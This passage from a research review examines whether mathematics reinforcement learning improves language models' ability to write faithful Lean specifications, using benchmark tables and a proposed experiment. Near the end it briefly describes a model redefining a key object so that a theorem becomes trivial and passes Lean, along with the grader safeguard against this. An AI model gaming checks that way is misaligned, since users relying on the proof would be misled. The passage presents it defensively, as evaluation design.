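| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both taught the model mathematics, but only reinforcement learning also improved its coding and preserved its instruction following. One prompt asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. The original model would have ranked 158 tokens in the fine-tuned copy's answer differently, including many instances of "wait" and "alternatively", compared with 14 tokens in the answer from the copy trained with reinforcement learning. These results matter for prover models because many of them are heavily fine-tuned.

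The index is less reliable than the scores because it divides by the starting score, which gives too much weight to tasks on which the model began near zero. ACPBench alone contributes a relative gain of 511%, compared with 37% for coding. The TI_other calculated from the published scores is about 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for fine-tuning, although the paper reports 79.6 and 68.6. Without ACPBench, the values drop to 15 and roughly zero. The starting score of 10.7% on ACPBench's multiple-choice questions is also lower than guessing would normally achieve, so it probably understates the model's initial ability because some answers weren't in the expected format.

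A small gain in mathematics also inflates the index. Another fine-tuned copy, trained to imitate shorter solutions, has a TI_other of 741.5 even though its coding score fell.

The comparison also has no copy trained by reinforcement learning on a different subject, so it can't separate the effect of mathematics from that of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning teaches a raw model to finish its answers in a usable form whatever the subject. The two methods also didn't use similar amounts of computation. The reinforcement-learning run generated about 1.15 million attempts, while the fine-tuned copy was trained on one and a half passes through its examples.

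### Longer reasoning and later training

In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared five kinds of mathematics training. Further pretraining on mathematical text improved one model on six of eight general reasoning tasks, while fine-tuning on short worked solutions lowered scores on six of the eight.

Training on long solutions had a different effect. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 817 mathematics examples with long, self-correcting solutions produced a model called LIMO and raised the score on a set of logic puzzles from 26.4% to 44.5%. To test whether length mattered, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the solutions in the training data of a similar model, s1.1. A model trained on the shortened solutions scored below s1.1 on seven of eight tests. The questions were the same, so the benefit seems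 to come more from learning to reason at length than from the mathematical content. Current frontier models already reason at length, so they may have little left to gain from this kind of training.

Zhou and colleagues also tested models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The models' results on HumanEval's programming tasks ranged from a large gain to a large loss.

| Starting model | Training | MATH, before and after | HumanEval, before and after |
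|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 59.2 → 85.0 | 79.8 → 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 61.8 → 78.7 | 79.3 → 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | 53.5 → 81.5 | 64.0 → 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 53.5 → 85.1 | 64.0 → 50.6 |

The model that improved most at mathematics lost 13 points at coding, a drop that a developer could not have detected from its mathematics score alone.

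In *Reasoning Curriculum*, Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked whether mathematics is a good subject to train on first. They briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics solutions, then used reinforcement learning, first on mathematics only and then on a mixture of mathematics, science, code, logic, tables and program simulation (working out a program's output or input by reasoning).

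After the mathematics-only stage, scores on code and simulation fell, and scores on logic stayed close to zero. But after training on the mixture, models that had gone through the mathematics stage did better than models that had skipped it. Qwen averaged 61.3 with the mathematics stage and 57.7 without it, and Llama averaged 51.5 with it and 47.0 without it. Some of this advantage may come from the extra training, whatever its subject.

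If specification works the same way, mathematics training might show no benefit at first but make later training on specifications more productive. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) cites Pang and colleagues as evidence that reasoning learned from mathematics transfers across subjects. Pang and colleagues' results support that claim for the whole procedure, but not for the mathematics stage alone.

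### Reruns and newer models in 2026

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base again on nearly the same mathematics data that Huan and colleagues used. They gave the same training to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. The table shows the scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test (scores in %) | Qwen | Gemma |
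|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| CodeContests (coding) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Tool use | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Qwen's starting score on ACPBench is 54.3%, five times what Huan and colleagues measured, which supports the suspicion that format caused the earlier low score. Qwen's TI_other is about 20 when calculated from these scores, using the same four tests of other reasoning and a slightly different set of mathematics tests. Gemma's would be about −34, but this means little because its mathematics barely improved.

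Qwen's instruction following also fell by 6.6 points, whereas Huan and colleagues had found no loss. The new run lasted 200 steps instead of 140, and the evaluation differed in several ways, so it is unclear why the results differ. The 2025 conclusion that reinforcement learning on mathematics transfers broadly now seems to apply only to one model in one set-up.

The warning about fine-tuning held up better, since both models scored below 25% on instruction following after imitating Qwen3-32B's solutions. But the harm may depend on whose solutions a model imitates. *ROSS* (2026) retrained a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on selected parts of the model's own mathematics attempts, and its scores rose on every coding and instruction-following test in the comparison. Plain fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts raised all three reported scores even more.

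Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by supposing that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes some strategies more common and others rarer. In their idealised model, which assumes among other things that the training problems have nothing in common internally, the chance of picking a strategy that works on a new task becomes

*P*(favoured and works) / *P*(favoured),

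where "favoured" means that training supports the strategy most strongly for tasks of this kind, and both probabilities are those of the original model.

For example, suppose a model drafts a postcondition by working through the cases in the description 20% of the time, adapting a remembered formula 50% of the time, and describing how to compute the answer 30% of the time. Only the first method gives a faithful specification. Training that improves the model's mathematics could raise or lower this 20% success rate. If training eliminates the use of remembered formulas and leaves the other two methods in the same proportion, the rate rises to 20 / (20 + 30) = 40%. If it leaves only computation, the rate falls to zero.

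Some evidence suggests that such reweighting happens. Across 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Qwen's success rate on CodeContests rose from 19.7% to 25.8% with a single attempt, but only from 63.1% to 63.7% with 1,024 attempts. The training mostly helped Qwen find solutions in fewer attempts that it could already reach with enough of them.

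Two other papers from 2026 also found limited transfer. *When Domains Interact* reports that training on logic problems brought a model to about 97% on a logic test, while training on mathematics left it at around 30%. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, models trained on competition mathematics did about as well as the original when they had one attempt at a coding problem. The version trained in conversation with a teacher did improve, however, when it could respond to feedback over several turns. People often write specifications with a compiler or a colleague pointing out errors, so a test that allows only one attempt might miss such a benefit.

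### How close these tasks are to specification

The before-and-after studies test skills that overlap with specification writing, but each task removes some of the difficulty.

| Task | Overlap with specification writing | Missing difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | Reading the text closely and handling its edge cases | Describing every correct output, instead of computing one |
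| Simulating a program | Working out what a precise text implies for one input, as in testing a draft | Writing the precise text |
| Logic puzzles | Reasoning with cases and quantifiers | Finding the constraints, which the puzzle supplies |
| Instruction following | Giving what the user asked for, such as a statement without a proof | Capturing the meaning of a request, since a program checks mainly its form |

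Coding is probably the skill closest to writing specifications. Yang and colleagues used the 164 HumanEval coding tasks for their specification benchmark, so a model that misreads a task description should do worse at both coding and specification. But Agarwal and colleagues found models that could write correct code for problems they failed to specify, so better coding is weak evidence of better specification. A model may also write a program that handles ties or repeats correctly by accident, but to write a specification it has to state what should happen in those cases.

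None of the four tasks penalises a specification for being too weak, which Tan identifies as the particular risk in software.

Finding counterexamples is closer to writing specifications, because a counterexample can expose a weak or false statement. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to produce counterexamples, and the models improved on four standard tests of mathematical reasoning. The reinforcement learning produced this improvement, not the imitation training before it. However, this is transfer from finding counterexamples to solving problems, and the worry about specification is about transfer in the opposite direction.

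The results suggest that training on numerical answers can improve some of the skills used in writing specifications, and that it usually does less damage than imitating another model's solutions. They are not enough to predict whether a particular model will write better or worse specifications. They are even weaker evidence about training on Lean proofs, because Huan, Zhou, Pang and Cheng and their colleagues all rewarded final answers to informal problems.

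### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to score one model's specifications before and after mathematics RLVR, though the appendix of a paper on another subject could contain such a result. The closest studies, such as *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) and *AuXSpec* (2026), measure before and after training, but they train the model to write formal statements or specifications, so they can't show whether the skill is a by-product of mathematics training.

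A suitable experiment would start with an open-weight model that already follows instructions and can write some correct Lean. With a raw model, learning the answer format could look like learning the skill, as it can in ACPBench. Researchers would then train separate copies as follows.

| Copy | Training by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Numerical | Informal mathematics problems with checked answers |
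| Lean | Proofs of formal statements that the prompt supplies |
| Combined | Half of each |
| Other subject | Questions with checkable answers but no mathematics, code or formal language, such as questions about tables |
| Random reward | The numerical problems, with rewards unrelated to correctness |

The last copy is needed because, as Pang and colleagues mention, earlier work raised mathematics scores substantially even with random rewards. If that copy also writes better specifications, the improvement can't come from learning to solve the problems.

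All copies should generate the same number of tokens and receive the same number of updates. Matching only the number of attempts could give the copies trained on mathematics more tokens, because that training often makes answers longer. Each kind of training should also run several times from different random seeds, because Cheng and colleagues found that scores on individual benchmarks moved erratically during training, especially for coding and planning.

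Every copy would then write specifications for theorems and programs that do not appear in any training set, and attempt proofs for the same problems. Researchers would report compile rate and faithfulness separately. They could check faithfulness with hidden test cases for programs, and with a fixed prover and corrected references for theorems. People who do not know which copy wrote a statement could judge the cases the prover leaves unsettled.

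The effect of mathematics is the difference between two changes, (*S*_math − *S*_start) − (*S*_other − *S*_start), where *S* is the share of faithful specifications. If the share is 40% at the start, 48% after mathematics and 46% after the other subject, the effect of mathematics is two percentage points. Comparing only the shares before and after mathematics would give eight points, because it would include the six that came from reinforcement learning in general.

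Detecting a two-point difference would take a large benchmark. If two copies of a model each score around 57% on VERINA's 189 problems, with one attempt per problem and chance affecting them independently, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about ten points. *AuXSpec* reports a gain well above that from direct training, which raised a 27-billion-parameter model's specification score on VERINA from 57.3% to 91.9%. But most of the changes in coding that Cheng and colleagues measured after mathematics training were under six points. The experiment would need more problems and many attempts at each, with the copies compared problem by problem.

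Two extra measurements would make the result easier to interpret. Scoring each copy on many attempts as well as on one would show whether training enabled it to write specifications it couldn't write before or just made good ones more frequent. Giving every copy the same short specification training and then scoring it again would reveal any delayed benefit like the one Pang and colleagues found.

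This work doesn't require a frontier developer, since academic groups have already done comparable training on models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) applied a similar design to a much larger open-weight model, Kimi K2.7 Code, training it on 1,700 coding tasks and testing it on six outside benchmarks. All six scores rose by 4.7 to 20 points. Someone could replace the coding tasks with mathematics and add specification benchmarks.

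### Why frontier models cannot fill the gap

A new frontier model often proves more theorems and writes better specifications than the one before it. Mathematics training may not explain both improvements, because the developer has usually changed other parts of the training too, such as the code and tool-use tasks, and may have added examples of formalization. Developers do not publish how much of each kind of training they use, so outsiders cannot compare two models that differ only in their mathematics training.

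Even a small change to the training mixture can affect a model's score. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to their 48,000 mathematics problems, Qwen scored 46.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test after training, instead of 33.1%. An outsider who knew only that the developer trained mainly on mathematics would have attributed the higher score to the mathematics problems. Knowing the proportions might still not be enough to explain a score, because *When Domains Interact* found that the order of subjects also affects the result.

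Correlations between benchmark scores do not show that training on mathematics improves other skills, because they would also appear if developers with more computing power and better data improved every skill separately. This applies to the strong correlations between models' scores in mathematics, programming and other reasoning, which Min and colleagues cite as a sign of a shared underlying capability. It also applies to the finding by Yang and colleagues that the two models with the best mathematics scores wrote the best specifications.

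The developers could settle the question by training a smaller model on their usual data mixture without the mathematics, using the freed computation to train on something else. Until one of them publishes such a result, frontier models' scores can show whether their skill at writing specifications is improving, but not why.

It may be enough for a funder to know that models are getting better at writing specifications, even if the cause was code or human feedback. The exception is when a developer bought or produced formalization data to teach specification. That improvement would come from deliberate spending and might not continue if the developer lost interest.

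## Mathematics: writing statements compared with proving them

Frontier models' scores can show whether statement writing has kept up with proving, but not how much mathematics training contributed to either skill. Models have become much better at both since 2024. On textbook mathematics, the best models now prove nearly everything in one standard benchmark, and few of their failures at stating theorems come from misreading the text. On recent research theorems, whether statement writing lags behind proving depends on how researchers score the statements.

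### How far proving has come

Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) tests whether models can find proofs of theorems from textbooks and graduate qualifying exams, in fields from measure theory to algebraic geometry. A model receives each theorem in ordinary language and in Lean. It has 40 turns to search Lean's library and run code, and can submit one proof for Lean to check.

*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying et al., 2026) reported the first results in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, proving 33.5% of 200 problems, while Gemini 3 Pro proved 18.5% and GPT-5.2 proved 13.5%. By 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and the specialised system AlephProver had each proved all 100 problems in the private test set. GPT-6 Astra and three other models had each proved 99. Opus 4.5 averaged more than an hour and $1.34 per problem, while Sonnet 5.5 averages under six minutes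 and $0.56.

Vals AI warns that scores on the current version are not comparable with earlier ones, so the rise from 33.5% to 100% is only approximate. But scores on the current version alone also rise steeply, from 26% of the problems proved by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, to 99% by its successor, Gemini 4 Argon.

Some of the low scores have little to do with mathematics. A model gets credit only if it submits a proof before its turns run out, and many models keep working until they have no turns left. Nearly all the proofs DeepSeek V4 submits are correct, but it scores 16% because it rarely submits one.

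Ravi and colleagues had six experienced Lean users write all the Lean statements in this benchmark, and at least one other person reviewed each statement. Vals AI explains that statements can go wrong in many ways, particularly when models write them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the scores, describes the statements as vetted. A perfect score therefore shows that a model can prove statements written by experts, but not whether it could have written them.

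### Statements before 2026

Results for writing statements are more mixed. In 2025, Poiroux and colleagues reported a best accuracy of 45.1% on undergraduate mathematics, achieved by GPT-4o, which scored 31.0% when it translated each problem only once.

An informal test from March 2026 suggests that later models did better, although its headline scores are low. *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark*, by the GitHub user igorrivin (2026), asked seven models to state 222 problems from a classic analysis textbook and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the results. GPT-5.4 came first with 38.3%, but the test counted 122 answers as errors because they were missing after timeouts and other failures. Of the 100 answers GPT-5.4 returned, 85 were correct. Of the answers they returned, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84 of 120 right and Claude Opus 4.6, grading itself, got 58 of 123.

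Every model in that test was missing at least 99 answers, probably because of the set-up rather than the difficulty of the problems. If so, Gemini 3.1 Pro could state about 70% of these problems in early 2026, while it proves only 26% of those in ProofBench. The comparison is rough because the two sets of problems differ and a single model did the grading, but it doesn't suggest that writing statements lagged behind proving them at that point.

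### Eight systems on the same textbook statements

Zhang and colleagues compared many more kinds of system on the same 227 statements from four open textbooks (97 in algebra, 63 in topology, 48 in real analysis and 19 in complex analysis). The books contain no Lean, so there were no reference translations. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, approved it.

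Seven systems had one attempt at each statement. The eighth, an agent built on GPT-5.2, could take up to 24 steps. It could get a draft from the Herald formalizer, look up names in Lean's library, search the web, and compile its drafts to see the error messages. The table's last column is the acceptance rate divided by the compile rate.

| System | Type | Compiled | Accepted | Share of compiling statements accepted |
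|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | Prover model | 11.1% | 4.6% | 42% |
| Goedel-Prover | Prover model | 20.7% | 6.2% | 30% |
| Herald | Formalizer | 21.6% | 10.1% | 47% |
| Kimina's formalizer | Formalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 37% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 23.8% | 19.8% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model | 28.6% | 27.3% | 95% |
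| GPT-5.2 agent | General model with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 66% |

Both Kimina models and StepFun-Formalizer ran on only 217 of the statements, which makes little difference. GPT-5.2's 19.8% is lower than the 31.0% that the older GPT-4o scored on a different set of undergraduate problems, so scores from the two benchmarks can't be combined into a single trend line.

The formalizers' results are surprisingly weak. In the miniF2F audit by Ospanov and colleagues, Kimina's formalizer clearly beat the general model o4-mini, but on university textbooks the order reverses. When each system gets a single attempt, the Kimina formalizer's statements still compile most often, but most of those that compile don't match the text. Its training on school and competition problems seems not to generalize far beyond them. Older formalizers may also use library names that have since changed, which would lower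 their compile rates but wouldn't explain the errors in meaning.

### What the prover models wrote

The prompt asked for a statement only, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The two prover models often returned proof commands, reasoning about a proof, malformed code, or no recognisable statement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, in these two models, skill at proving does not transfer to writing faithful statements on request. This is what one would expect if training on proofs makes models tend to attempt a proof even when asked only for a statement.

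The habit can't be the whole explanation, because the provers also did badly when they produced a valid statement. Goedel-Prover's statements compiled almost as often as GPT-5.2's (20.7% compared with 23.8%), but the judges accepted only 30% of those that compiled, compared with 83% for GPT-5.2. Nearly all of Goedel-Prover's shortfall therefore came from statements that compiled but had the wrong meaning. A later review of the 32 Goedel-Prover statements that GPT-5.2 had rejected classed 31 as real translation errors, so the judges were not simply too strict. Many errors across the one-attempt systems were obvious, such as tautologies, conclusions that were just "true", or assumptions that can never hold.

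This is the pattern to expect if proof training teaches a model Lean's syntax but not how to capture what a text means. The study doesn't establish that cause, because it has no scores for the general models from which the provers were built, and those models might have done just as badly or worse. GPT-5.2 is a poor substitute for them because it differs from the provers in much more than its training on proofs.

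Aristotle, another system developed for proving, did much better. It translated 59 of the textbook statements, and 53 of the translations compiled. A majority of human reviewers judged 47 of the 59 translations (80%) faithful. Aristotle runs in Harmonic's own environment with its own tools, so it had advantages that the two prover models lacked. The result shows that a system built around proving can also write good statements, but it doesn't show that the system learned to do so by proving.

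### Better Lean or better reading?

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out after the original comparison. Zhang and colleagues gave each model one attempt at every statement, without tools, and used GPT-5.2 as the only judge because Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer available. Each model had 83.3% of its statements accepted, compared with 20.7% for GPT-5.2 with one attempt and the same judge.

The table reports compilation and acceptance separately, and its last column gives the rejections that were due to real translation errors. Human reviewers identified the agent's errors, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol identified those of the other three systems in the two-stage review described earlier.

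| System | Compiled, of 227 | Accepted | Share of compiling statements accepted | Real errors among rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 54 | 47 | 87% | 5 of 7 |
| GPT-5.2 agent | 198 | 134 | 68% | 53 of 64 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 214 | 189 | 88% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 218 | 189 | 87% | 3 of 29 |

By a simple calculation, nearly all of the improvement is in writing valid Lean. If GPT-5.2 had compiled 214 statements and 87% of them had still been accepted, it would have had 186 accepted, only three fewer than Astra. That would mean the newer models are much better at Lean but no better at capturing what a text means.

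That conclusion is too pessimistic, because the 54 statements that GPT-5.2 got to compile were probably easier than the rest. In the agent results where GPT-5.2 could compile its drafts but had no other tools, the number of statements that compiled rose by 149, to 203. The number that both judges accepted rose from 45 to 127. That increase of 82 is 55% of the increase in compiled statements, whereas both judges had accepted 83% of the first 54. This suggests that GPT-5.2 also has more trouble with the meaning of the statements that it can't initially write in valid Lean.

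Astra compiled slightly more statements than this agent, and 88% of them were accepted, a share about 20 points higher than the agent's. Part of that difference may come from the way the agent worked, since a model that keeps changing a statement until it compiles can lose the original meaning. But this happened to few statements that were already right. Adding compiler feedback gained 90 accepted statements and lost eight, and some of those eight would have been lost by chance in a second run.

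The fixed judge also hides progress, because most of its rejections of the newer models' statements were mistaken. The errors found on review are a better measure, and they make up 9% of GPT-5.2's compiling statements with one attempt, 0.5% of Astra's and 1.4% of Opus 5.5's. These figures are minimums, because the review covered only rejected statements and probably missed some errors among them.

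Together, the results suggest that the newer models are better both at Lean and at capturing meaning, and that better Lean accounts for most of the visible gain. Another reason for caution is that the textbooks are public, so the newer models may have seen the statements in training. The books contain no Lean to copy, but familiarity with a theorem could still help a model supply an assumption that the text leaves implicit.

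### What compiler feedback does to meaning

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of compiler feedback, the check that training on Lean proofs supplies in abundance. They ran the GPT-5.2 agent with all eight combinations of three tools: compiler feedback, search and drafts from Herald. On average, compiler feedback raised the compile rate by 49.3 points but the acceptance rate by only 27.2, because the other 22.1 points were statements that compiled but failed the check of meaning.

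Human reviewers confirmed that most such failures by the full agent were real. In one textbook exercise, a complex analytic function *g* on a region *Z* has a logarithm exactly when *g* is never zero and takes every loop in *Z* to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version of the second condition requires only that for every loop in *Z* there is some loop that can shrink to a point. This doesn't involve the image of the original loop, so a loop that stays at one point always satisfies it.

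The Lean statement therefore means that every analytic function without zeros has a logarithm. This is false for *g*(*z*) = *z* on the plane with zero removed, so a prover could have exposed the mistake. The compiler could not detect it because each part of the statement has the right type.

Search, by contrast, raised acceptance by 8.5 points on average without measurably increasing the number of statements that compiled but failed. When the agent already had compiler feedback, adding search cut those failures from 76 to 57. With search, the agent could look up what a library definition means instead of trying names until one compiled. Herald's drafts made no measurable difference to acceptance.

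With compiler feedback available, the judges accepted 82.9% of statements that the agent finished in one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Difficult statements take more steps, so the repairs may not have caused the errors. Even so, a long run is a warning sign that users miss if they see only the final, compiling statement.

Performance also varied from run to run more than the averages show. Adding search to compiler feedback made 30 statements acceptable and 25 others unacceptable. The full agent succeeded on 131 statements, but there were 175 on which at least one of the eight tool combinations succeeded. GPT-5.2 could evidently write faithful versions of many statements that it got wrong on a given run, but there was no equivalent of a proof checker to identify the faithful versions.

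### The same models at both tasks

GPT-5.2 was better at stating theorems than at proving them, but GPT-6 Astra is better at proving them. With tools, GPT-5.2 wrote acceptable statements for 57.7% of the textbook theorems and proved 13.5% of the problems in the first ProofBench test. Astra writes acceptable statements for 83.3% of the theorems without tools and proves 99% of the problems on the current version of ProofBench.

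Part of this reversal comes from the scoring. Of Astra's 38 failures at stating theorems, 13 were statements that did not compile and one was a confirmed translation error. The reviewers attributed the other 24 to the judge or to defective textbook sentences. The 14 clear failures amount to 6% of the statements. By the same count, GPT-5.2 with one attempt failed on 178, or 78%. The failure rate at proving fell further, from 86.5% to 1%, although the benchmark changed in between.

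The true failure rate for statements is somewhat higher, because nobody reviewed the 189 that GPT-5.2 accepted. When an expert checked 70 accepted statements by the older agent, 67 were faithful. If the same proportion held for Astra, about eight of its accepted statements would be wrong, bringing its failures to roughly 10%. These errors matter most to anyone relying on a proof because, unlike a statement that doesn't compile, they pass unnoticed.

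The conditions also favoured proving, because ProofBench gave the models a compiler and 40 turns, while Astra wrote each statement in one attempt. In *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), which tested proofs of advanced theorems, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 70.9% of 230 tasks when it could use tools and revise its work, and 2.6% when it had to answer at once. With a compiler, Astra could presumably repair many of the 13 statements that failed to compile, though GPT-5.2's results suggest that some of the repaired statements would be unfaithful.

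Several rejections involved faulty source sentences, a problem that better Lean can't solve. One textbook sentence about the compactness of a product of two spaces is false when one of the spaces is empty. Opus 5.5 added the missing assumption, and GPT-5.2 rejected the result, while Astra translated the sentence literally and received full marks. For a different faulty sentence, GPT-5.2 rejected Astra's literal translation and accepted Opus 5.5's repair. Whether a formalizer should repair a mistake in the source or reproduce it depends on what the user wants, so a benchmark that doesn't specify this in advance will count a reasonable choice as an error.

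### Recent research theorems

Textbook theorems mostly use concepts that Lean's library already defines. In *FormalTCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on less familiar material, using one central theorem from each of 143 papers from leading theoretical computer science conferences in 2025 and 2026. They chose recent papers partly because earlier benchmarks, such as LCS-Bench, draw on textbooks that models may have seen in training.

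For the statement task, a model received the theorem in ordinary language and had to write it in Lean, including any definitions it needed. Under the BEq+ score, a statement counts only if an automatic search proves it equivalent to the experts' version. For the proof task, the model received the experts' Lean statement and definitions, and succeeded if any of eight attempts produced a valid proof. Each model could compile its drafts in a coding environment.

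| Model | Statements (%) | Proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.2 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.5 | 26.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.1 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 8.4 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 7.0 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8 | 14.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.1 | 7.7 |

Every model scored at least twice as high on proofs as on statements, and Wang and colleagues call translating statements the sharpest bottleneck in automating this kind of research. The two skills improve together across the models. From Haiku 4.5 to Opus 5, the statement score rises more than fivefold and the proof score less than fourfold. The failure rate, however, drops more for proofs (from 92.3% to 71.3%) than for statements (from 97.9% to 88.8%).

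They also compare the 11.2% with Opus 5's score of 68.7 for proofs in ordinary language. That comparison means little, because the 68.7 is an average grade out of 100 from a language-model judge, with partial credit for logic and clarity, while the statement score includes no partial credit.

### How much of the gap is the metric?

In tests by Poiroux and colleagues, BEq+ passed only 48.3% of faithful statements, though 98% of the statements it passed were faithful. If these rates held in FormalTCS, Opus 5's true score for writing statements would be about 23% (0.98 × 11.2 / 0.483), which would remove most of the gap with the 28.7% for proofs. The gap would disappear if BEq+ passed only 38% of faithful statements. If it passed only 25%, the statement score would be about 44%, well above the proof score.

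BEq+ probably recognises fewer faithful statements in FormalTCS than in its original tests, which used undergraduate problems. One of the research theorems in FormalTCS is that a linear-time construction can turn a certain sparse version of a graph into another sparse graph that preserves the minimum cuts between all pairs of points. To state this in Lean, a model must define both kinds of sparse graph and what counts as one step of computation. Two experts could make different, equally sensible choices, and a short automatic search would be unlikely to prove their statements equivalent.

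GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 10.5% on the statement task, but it also drafted the benchmark's reference statements, and 69% of those needed no substantive corrections from experts. Drafting was easier because the model had the source paper and an expert-checked plan of the proof. Still, a model that usually writes acceptable statements with the paper seems unlikely to fail about 90% of the time without it.

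The same figures offer some support for a real gap. Experts corrected 31% of the drafted statements but only 15% of the drafted Lean proofs. The difference is partly due to earlier filtering. Lean had already rejected the invalid proofs, so the experts were mainly checking whether the valid ones followed the paper's argument, while the statements had passed only a check of syntax and types. But specifications are difficult in practice for the same reason, since people have to catch more of the errors.

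In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used another scoring method and got a very different result. They used a pipeline of models to write Lean statements for 398 theorems from 138 papers at two of the same conferences. One model translated each statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original theorem. A statement passed only if GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both agreed that its meaning matched the original and that it wasn't trivial. Of the 398 statements, 221 (55.5%) passed.

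Model judges accepted ordinary-language proofs of 23.6% of the same 398 theorems from the best model configuration and 25.4% from the best agent design, counting a theorem as proved if any of five runs succeeded. Here the models were about twice as successful at stating theorems as at proving them, the reverse of the result in FormalTCS. Neither result settles the matter. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call their statements provisional, and the two judges may miss the same errors when research concepts are unfamiliar. The models also didn't have to write their proofs in Lean.

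The true share of faithful statements for current research theorems could therefore be from about a tenth to more than half. Human experts could narrow this range by grading a random sample of the FormalTCS statements that failed BEq+. Until then, the 11.2% is weak evidence that statement writing lags behind proving.

### When the definitions have to be invented

For a whole theory, much of the specification lies in the definitions, and a single bad definition can spoil every theorem that uses it. The informal test by igorrivin includes a small example, a theorem about sequences that are evenly spread over the interval from 0 to 1. The text defines even spread by the proportion of terms that fall in each subinterval. All seven models failed to state the theorem correctly, most often because they computed this proportion by dividing one natural number by another. Such a definition compiles,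 but Lean rounds the division down, so the "proportion" is 1 if every term falls in the subinterval and 0 otherwise.

Research projects contain layers of such definitions. Poiroux and colleagues built a second benchmark, RLM25, from 619 statements in six research-level Lean projects. They found that 2025 methods performed poorly on these statements without the proper context. A correct translation has to use the project's own definitions, so a model needs them in its input to translate reliably.

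Newer models can build a good deal of theory when trying to prove something. The 341 tasks in AutoformBench come from 24 advanced sources, and Arnal and colleagues chose theorems that Lean's library does not cover directly. With a spending limit of $200 per task, GPT-6 Astra proved 281 of them (82%). It introduced new definitions in 73% of its successful solutions and extra lemmas in 93%. About 94% of the proof code was this supporting material rather than proofs of the target theorems.

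These definitions had to be useful, but they did not have to match anyone's intention. If Astra defined an auxiliary object oddly but still proved the target theorem, the proof was no worse for it. Human experts had written the target statements and the definitions they depend on, a second expert had reviewed them, and the benchmark's designers then checked them with help from frontier models. Astra's score therefore shows that it can invent workable definitions, but not whether it could have written the 341 statements.

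This distinction also matters for judging large formalization projects. Arnal and colleagues mention an automated pipeline that has worked through 26 textbooks and Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A reader can check that statement in Lean in a minute and ignore every intermediate definition, because an error in one of them can't make the final result false once Lean has accepted the proof. Readers of a formalized textbook want to reuse its definitions, so every definition needs checking.

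Most system specifications are more like the textbook, because their top-level claims depend on many definitions of their own. This creates a risk, because a model could redefine a key object so that the theorem became trivial, and Lean would accept the proof. AutoformBench's graders protect against this by freezing the experts' definitions. After each run, they copy the model's work into a fresh version of the task and confirm that it proves exactly the original statement.

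## Software: writing specifications compared with writing code and proofs

In 2025, language models were far worse at proving programs correct than at specifying them. By 2026, they were about equally good at both on short programs, and which skill looked weaker depended on how researchers scored the specifications. Models still often write specifications that allow incorrect behaviour when the problems are harder or the code may contain bugs.

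### VERINA in 2025

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing code, specifications and proofs for the same 189 short Lean tasks. One task is to remove the element at position *k* from an array. The precondition requires *k* to be smaller than the array's length. The postcondition requires the result to be one element shorter, with everything before position *k* unchanged and everything after it moved one place earlier.

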